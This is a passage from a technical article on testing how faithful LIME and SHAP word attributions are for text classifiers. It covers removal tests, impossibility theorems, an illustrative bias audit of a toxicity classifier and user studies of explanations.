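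A classifier often has to handle texts from a different domain than its training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that removal scores often rose on such texts. Choosing words at random sometimes scored better than several of the explainers. They tested other attribution methods, so their results do not show how often random choice would score better than LIME or SHAP.

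LIME's scores also seem to rise when a classifier is given texts from outside its training data, as the six classifiers in the Yelp comparison were. For BERT trained on IMDB, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.37 on IMDB reviews and 0.45 on both Yelp and SST-2. Normalising the scores did not remove the difference.

Text length explains the differences in scores between datasets better than domain does. The IMDB reviews have a median of 132 words, compared with 52 for Yelp and 19 for SST-2. For BERT trained on Yelp, LIME scored 0.50 on Yelp, 0.53 on the shorter SST-2 texts and 0.47 on the longer IMDB reviews, so switching to another dataset could raise or lower its score. All three datasets consist of reviews, and switching to a different kind of text, such as legal letters, might have a much larger effect.

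Someone who moves a classifier to a new kind of text should therefore rerun the random baseline on it. A higher raw score for LIME or SHAP might only mean that the new texts are shorter, or that removing any words changes the classifier's output more than it did before.

### Which findings recur

The table compares the four main studies. The scores in its last two rows are ranges across Delaunay's two tasks and two questions.

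| Study | Classifiers | Test operator | Compared with | LIME | SHAP or Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, 2020 | CNN, LSTM, BERT | Mask token | Random scores, eight other explainers | 1st to 9th on a mean of five properties | 3rd to 8th on the same mean |
| Hase and colleagues, 2021 | BERT, RoBERTa | Attention masking | Random search, gradients | Beat gradients; lost to search on sufficiency | Not tested |
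| Edin and colleagues, 2025 | BERT, RoBERTa | Mask token | Best and worst possible orders | Usually second of four on comprehensiveness | Not in the main figures |
| Delaunay, 2026 | 0.8-billion-parameter decision model | Deletion | Random words, occlusion | Comprehensiveness 0.46 to 0.66 | Comprehensiveness 0.42 to 0.66 |
| Delaunay, 2026 | The same model | Mask string | Random words, occlusion | Comprehensiveness 0.41 to 0.58 | Comprehensiveness 0.34 to 0.58 |

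On short texts, LIME and SHAP both find words that matter more than randomly chosen ones. Zhou and Shah found this with RoBERTa, and Delaunay found it with a current model under two operators. Both times LIME and SHAP scored below random, the texts were long film reviews and the score was an average that included much more than faithfulness.

A second recurring result is that other methods score higher than LIME. Searches that optimise the measure beat it on short texts, though this is partly circular because they are scored on what they optimise. DecompX also beat LIME on nearly all the classifiers, and its lead is not circular because it doesn't optimise anything.

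Neither LIME nor SHAP has done consistently better across the tests. LIME tends to do better when the test removes a few words, and KernelSHAP when it keeps only a few, at least in tests that delete words rather than replace them. KernelSHAP also did better on planted rules that any one of several words could trigger. When a prediction rests on one or two clear words, the number of samples should matter more than the choice of method.

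How LIME compares with gradient methods depends on the version of the gradient and the architecture of the classifier, so a ranking of the methods on an LSTM is a poor guide to BERT, and one on BERT may be a poor guide to a decision model. The largest gap in the evidence is on long documents. The studies that include them used BERT-era classifiers, while Delaunay's texts are sentence pairs and short notes. A tester therefore still has to measure how well LIME or KernelSHAP ranks the words of a 500-word document for a current language model.

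## What a test result says about trusting an explanation

Suppose LIME's top words beat random words in 80% of comparisons on 500 film reviews, and still do so when the tester fills the gaps with words from other texts. This is good evidence that the words LIME ranks highest change the output more, on average, than other words do, but only for this classifier, reviews like these and these removal operators.

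The claim may not hold if any of those conditions changes. When the classifier is a language model, the prompt is another condition. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 five differently worded prompts for classifying film-review sentences, and the win rate of its attention explanations ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. A developer who rewords the prompt after an explanation passes the test should therefore run the test again. The win rate can also change with the number of words kept. On German texts, GPT-2's attention explanations had a win rate of 47.2% when the test kept a tenth of the tokens and 66.6% when it kept half.

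### What a pass leaves open

A user can't tell from an average win rate which explanations to believe. An average of 80% could mean that every explanation beat 80% of its random sets of words, or that 400 explanations beat all of theirs and 100 beat none. When Basu and Chakraborty tested BERT on 500 film-review sentences, LIME's top words preserved the prediction better than those of three other explainers, but the result was statistically significant for only 11.4% of the sentences. Many of the other explanations may still be right, because short sentences have few sets of words to compare and the correction for multiple tests is strict.

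A significant result on one text applies only to the top words as a set. If LIME picks "dull" and "film", the pair may affect the prediction more than most other pairs because of "dull" alone.

A pass also doesn't mean that the classifier has a good reason for its prediction. The newsgroup classifier that took "Posting" as a sign of atheism had a terrible reason, yet an explanation that ranks "Posting" first should pass. Basu and Chakraborty warn that a model may faithfully rely on spurious correlations. A developer looking for faults wants to find such cases, but a manager would be wrong to take the pass as approval of the classifier.

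A pass also doesn't predict what happens when someone rewords the text. Deleting "dull" from the three-word text lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.15, but replacing it with "tedious" might not lower it at all. Conversely, replacing words with small weights can change the prediction. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), a study of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output, describes a film-review sentence that a classifier called positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 in size. Replacing three of those words, "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", flipped the prediction to negative.

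LIME's small weights may have been accurate for the effect of deleting words, since "devoid" added evidence that was not in the original sentence. The edited sentence is also odd English, so it is an imperfect example of a natural rewording. Still, a reader who used the weights to predict the effect of the edit would have been wrong.

### Finding the cause of a fail

Suppose instead that LIME's top words do no better than random ones. LIME may have ranked the words badly. But the operator may have disturbed the classifier so much that the choice of words hardly mattered, or the important words may be able to stand in for one another. A few extra runs usually narrow this down:

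1. Confirm that the explanation is for the predicted label and uses the same units of text as the test. Then rerun the explainer with new seeds and several times as many samples. If the top words keep changing, sampling noise is at least part of the problem.
2. Repeat the test with a second operator and a new random baseline. If the explanation fails with only one operator, check how the classifier copes when each operator removes random words. A sharp fall in accuracy on long texts points to the operator.
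3. Search for the best set of the same number of words. If the search finds a set with a much larger effect, the explanation missed it. If the search barely beats random words, no explanation could have passed at that length.
4. Delete the top words one at a time and then together, to see whether they interact.

If deleting several words together lowers the classifier's output far more than the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone, the words are redundant. The fix is then to remove more words at once in the test rather than replace the explainer.

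Step 2 needs care if the explainer and the test share an operator. If a LIME explanation based on deletion passes a deletion test but fails a replacement test, the pass is as suspect as the failure. The case against the explainer is strongest when its top words are stable, it fails with both operators, and a search finds words that score much better with both.

### The impossibility theorems

Most people read an explanation to answer a question about the classifier, such as whether its output would rise if a feature increased. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine when attribution scores can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value,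 here the model's average output over a baseline distribution.

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME's scores need not add up to this difference.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that the baseline distribution includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which is usually true of moderate-sized neural networks.

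Now suppose a user must decide between two possibilities, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", from the scores alone. Specificity is the user's chance of accepting the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models in the class. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

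Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof builds two models that have the same score but differ in the way the user is asking about. Suppose each model has one feature and returns 0.6 for the input. Close to the input, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. Further away, the outputs can be chosen so that both models average 0.4 over the baseline. Completeness then requires both scores to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the user cannot tell from the score which model they have. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

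This is a worst-case result, and a classifier trained on real data might never behave like the constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. In one very simple family of curves, any complete and linear method gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong for at least a quarter of the models. The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tried to infer from the scores whether the output rose with a feature and whether it was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

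None of the experiments used text. The proof also needs a feature with more than a few possible values, whereas SHAP and LIME usually treat a word as either present or absent. So the theorem doesn't show that SHAP scores are useless for predicting the effect of deleting a word. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

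A similar gap does appear with only two words. Suppose a classifier returns these probabilities of "negative":

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.60 |
| bad | 0.90 |
| not bad | 0.30 |

The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of +0.40 (added to nothing) and −0.30 (added to "not"), which is 0.05. This positive score suggests that "bad" pushes the text towards "negative". Yet deleting "bad" from "not bad" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.30 to 0.60. The score is a correct Shapley value, but it is the wrong number for predicting the effect of this deletion.

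Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question concretely and then querying the model. To find out whether a numerical feature affects the output, for instance, a tester can draw $n$ random values of it within a distance $\delta$ and see whether the output changes. If the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, this test raises no false alarms and detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

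$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a probability of 0.92. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

### Auditing a toxicity classifier

Direct questions are often easier to test with text, because few words are worth trying. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a website's toxic-comment classifier reacts to the word "Muslim". The auditor could run SHAP on comments that contain the word and look for high scores. These invented outputs from two classifiers show how that could go wrong.

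| Text | Toxicity, classifier A | Toxicity, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| My neighbour is Muslim | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| My neighbour is | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| My neighbour is Christian | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| My neighbour is tall | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Deleting "Muslim" lowers classifier A's output by 0.30 and leaves classifier B's unchanged. But classifier A gives higher scores to any mention of religion and scores the two religions almost alike, while classifier B gives higher scores specifically to mentions of Muslims. The deletion doesn't change classifier B's output because classifier B also happens to give a high score to the incomplete sentence that remains.

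SHAP and LIME based on deletion cannot detect the difference between "Muslim" and "Christian" in this sentence, however many samples they use. They never query the classifier on a sentence containing "Christian", so two classifiers could agree on every fragment, get identical scores, and still treat the swapped sentence differently. A swap measures the difference directly:

1. Run SHAP or LIME on harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flagged, and list the identity terms that often rank high. Add every other term that the website's policy or the law protects, since an explainer can miss a term that is rare in the sample or redundant with another word.
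2. Collect several hundred sentences in which one term can replace another without making the sentence more or less toxic. People who have not seen the classifier's outputs should check this.
3. Put each term into each sentence, along with a neutral word such as "tall", and record the outputs.
4. Subtract the outputs within each sentence, average the differences, and bootstrap the sentences to get a confidence interval. If many sentences come from one template, resample the templates instead.
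5. Count how often a swap moves a sentence across the threshold for flagging it.

In an invented result with 400 sentences, the average toxicity score is 0.31 with "Muslim" and 0.22 with "Christian", a difference of 0.09 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.11). The classifier flags 31 sentences in both versions, 31 only with "Muslim" and 3 only with "Christian". The auditor can report that changing "Christian" to "Muslim" nearly doubled the number of flagged sentences, from 34 to 62, which is far easier to act on than an average SHAP score.

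Six terms in 400 sentences take 2,400 classifier calls. LIME makes 5,000 by default to explain a single sentence.

The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference matters, and swap some ordinary nouns, such as "teacher" and "farmer", to see how much the output changes when nobody expects it to. The audit covers only the chosen terms and sentences, so it could miss a bias against a dialect or against names. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If "Muslim" raises the score in sentences about travel and lowers it in sentences about food, the auditor should report the two groups of sentences separately. SHAP and LIME can then suggest which other words in the sentence to vary.

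### Whether explanations help people

The audit lets a reader learn something about the classifier without interpreting word scores. Most explanations, however, go to people who must interpret the highlighted words, and agreement with human judgement is weak evidence that the highlights are faithful. Basu and Chakraborty compared the words that attention and gradient explanations selected on e-SNLI with the words that people had highlighted. Across three language models, the correlation between this overlap and the explanation's win rate stayed between -0.04 and 0.04.

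With roughly 400 texts per model, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a weak relationship could still exist. LIME and SHAP might also behave differently. But a tester who has only measured agreement with human highlights should not expect that agreement to predict the result of a removal test.

Faithfulness alone doesn't establish whether explanations help people, which also depends on when people see them. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to guess a small neural network's output from a text with its top words highlighted. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 85.1% of the time with LIME's words and 52.2% with random words. LIME helped most when the classifier was wrong. On positive reviews that the classifier had called negative, LIME's top ten words raised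 workers' accuracy from 35.5% to 74.8%.

The workers saw the highlights while guessing, and words such as "hilarious" largely give away the label. The study had no group without highlights, so the random highlights may have misled people and lowered the comparison figure. The result shows that people can infer the label from the words LIME highlights, but not that they learned how the classifier would classify another review.

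Nguyen also checked whether explanations with better deletion scores were more helpful. On film reviews, the correlation between an explanation's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the classifier was right and which label it gave. On newsgroup posts that the classifier correctly labelled with one of the two topics, the correlation was −0.16.

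An explanation can score well on a deletion test and still confuse readers, as happened with one email from the atheism newsgroup. The classifier confidently assigned the email to Christianity, and deleting a few highlighted words changed its prediction. But those words included "thank", "mail" and "question", which meant nothing to the workers asked to guess the prediction. They saw that the email was about atheism and wrongly guessed that the classifier had predicted atheism.

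Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output when the explanations can't give away the answer. In one test, students studied 16 examples of the classifier's predictions and predicted its output on new inputs, then did the same after studying those examples with explanations. In the other, they saw an explanation of the original input and predicted the output for an edited version. Across both tests, LIME raised students' accuracy by only 0.99 percentage points on film-review sentences (95% interval about −9 to +11), compared with 11.25 points on a table of census data.

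The interval is wide enough to include both a useful and a harmful effect on text. Students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five explanation methods on text, 4.78 out of 7, but the study found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense to them is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

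*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence that a review was genuine or fake. Participants could watch the output change as they typed. After every two practice reviews with highlights, they edited one without them. Practicing with LIME or Integrated Gradients did not help people lower BERT's confidence more than practicing without explanations.

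A different kind of explanation did help. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants the words with the largest weights in that model. These words are probably easier to reuse than a LIME explanation because they apply to every review rather than just one. People also lose much of the benefit when they can no longer see an explanation. With a linear classifier, participants who could see its weights changed the classifier's label for 36.7% of practice reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who could not. On the reviews without highlights, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%.

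*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reported that people inferred a classifier's output more accurately with explanations based on broader concepts than without any explanation. As in Nguyen's study, participants had the explanations in front of them, so the result does not show what they would predict on new texts.

### What to report, and how much evidence each use needs

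Sarpong and Commey argue that trustworthy use of attribution scores requires reporting the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies of all kinds of data. For a removal test of SHAP or LIME on text, a credible report states at least the following:

- the exact classifier, its accuracy on the test texts and, for a language model, the full prompt
- the number, source and typical length of the texts, with results for each label
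- the explainer's version, number of samples, seeds and kernel width, the units it scores, and whether it explains probabilities or log-odds
- what the explainer puts in place of an absent word
- at least two removal operators for the test, with a separate result for each
- how many words the test removed at each step, and the formula that turned the falls into a score
- the score of random words for the same texts and operators, and how many random sets the tester drew
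- a confidence interval over texts, and how much the scores vary between texts
- the classifier's output on an empty text, and its accuracy after random removals
- which of these choices the tester made before seeing any results

Comparing classifiers also requires the best score that any removal order could reach on each one. If a tester planted a word to check the explainer, the report should include the result even if the explainer missed the word.

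An explanation needs stronger evidence for some uses than for others. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, reports separate human evaluations of how well explanation methods reveal a classifier's behaviour, justify its predictions and help people investigate uncertain ones. The methods differed in how well they served these purposes, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

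| Use | Claim that needs support | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | This word is worth investigating | A clear lead over random words, then a direct check of the suspected fault |
| Audit | The classifier treats these groups differently | Swaps across many sentences, with a confidence interval |
| Contesting a decision | This word changed the result for this person | Tests on that person's text, with the classifier that made the decision |

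Debugging requires the least evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a developer can check a false lead quickly. If LIME highlights "Posting", the developer can count how often the word occurs with each label in a few minutes, and can delete the header lines from some posts to see whether the classifier depends on them. The larger risk is a fault that LIME never highlights, so the developer still has reason to look for faults when the explanations show none.

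Someone contesting a decision needs evidence about their own text, which an average over other people's texts cannot provide. Suppose a screening system rejects a job application, and SHAP ranks the mention of a two-year career break as the biggest influence on the result. The applicant's adviser should ask for the system's output on the same application with the break removed, and with it described in several other natural ways. If the output crosses the threshold for an interview in most of these versions, the applicant has good evidence that the break decided the result, whatever score SHAP gave it. If it never does, the SHAP score is a weak basis for a complaint about the break, though the system may still have rejected the applicant for some other bad reason.
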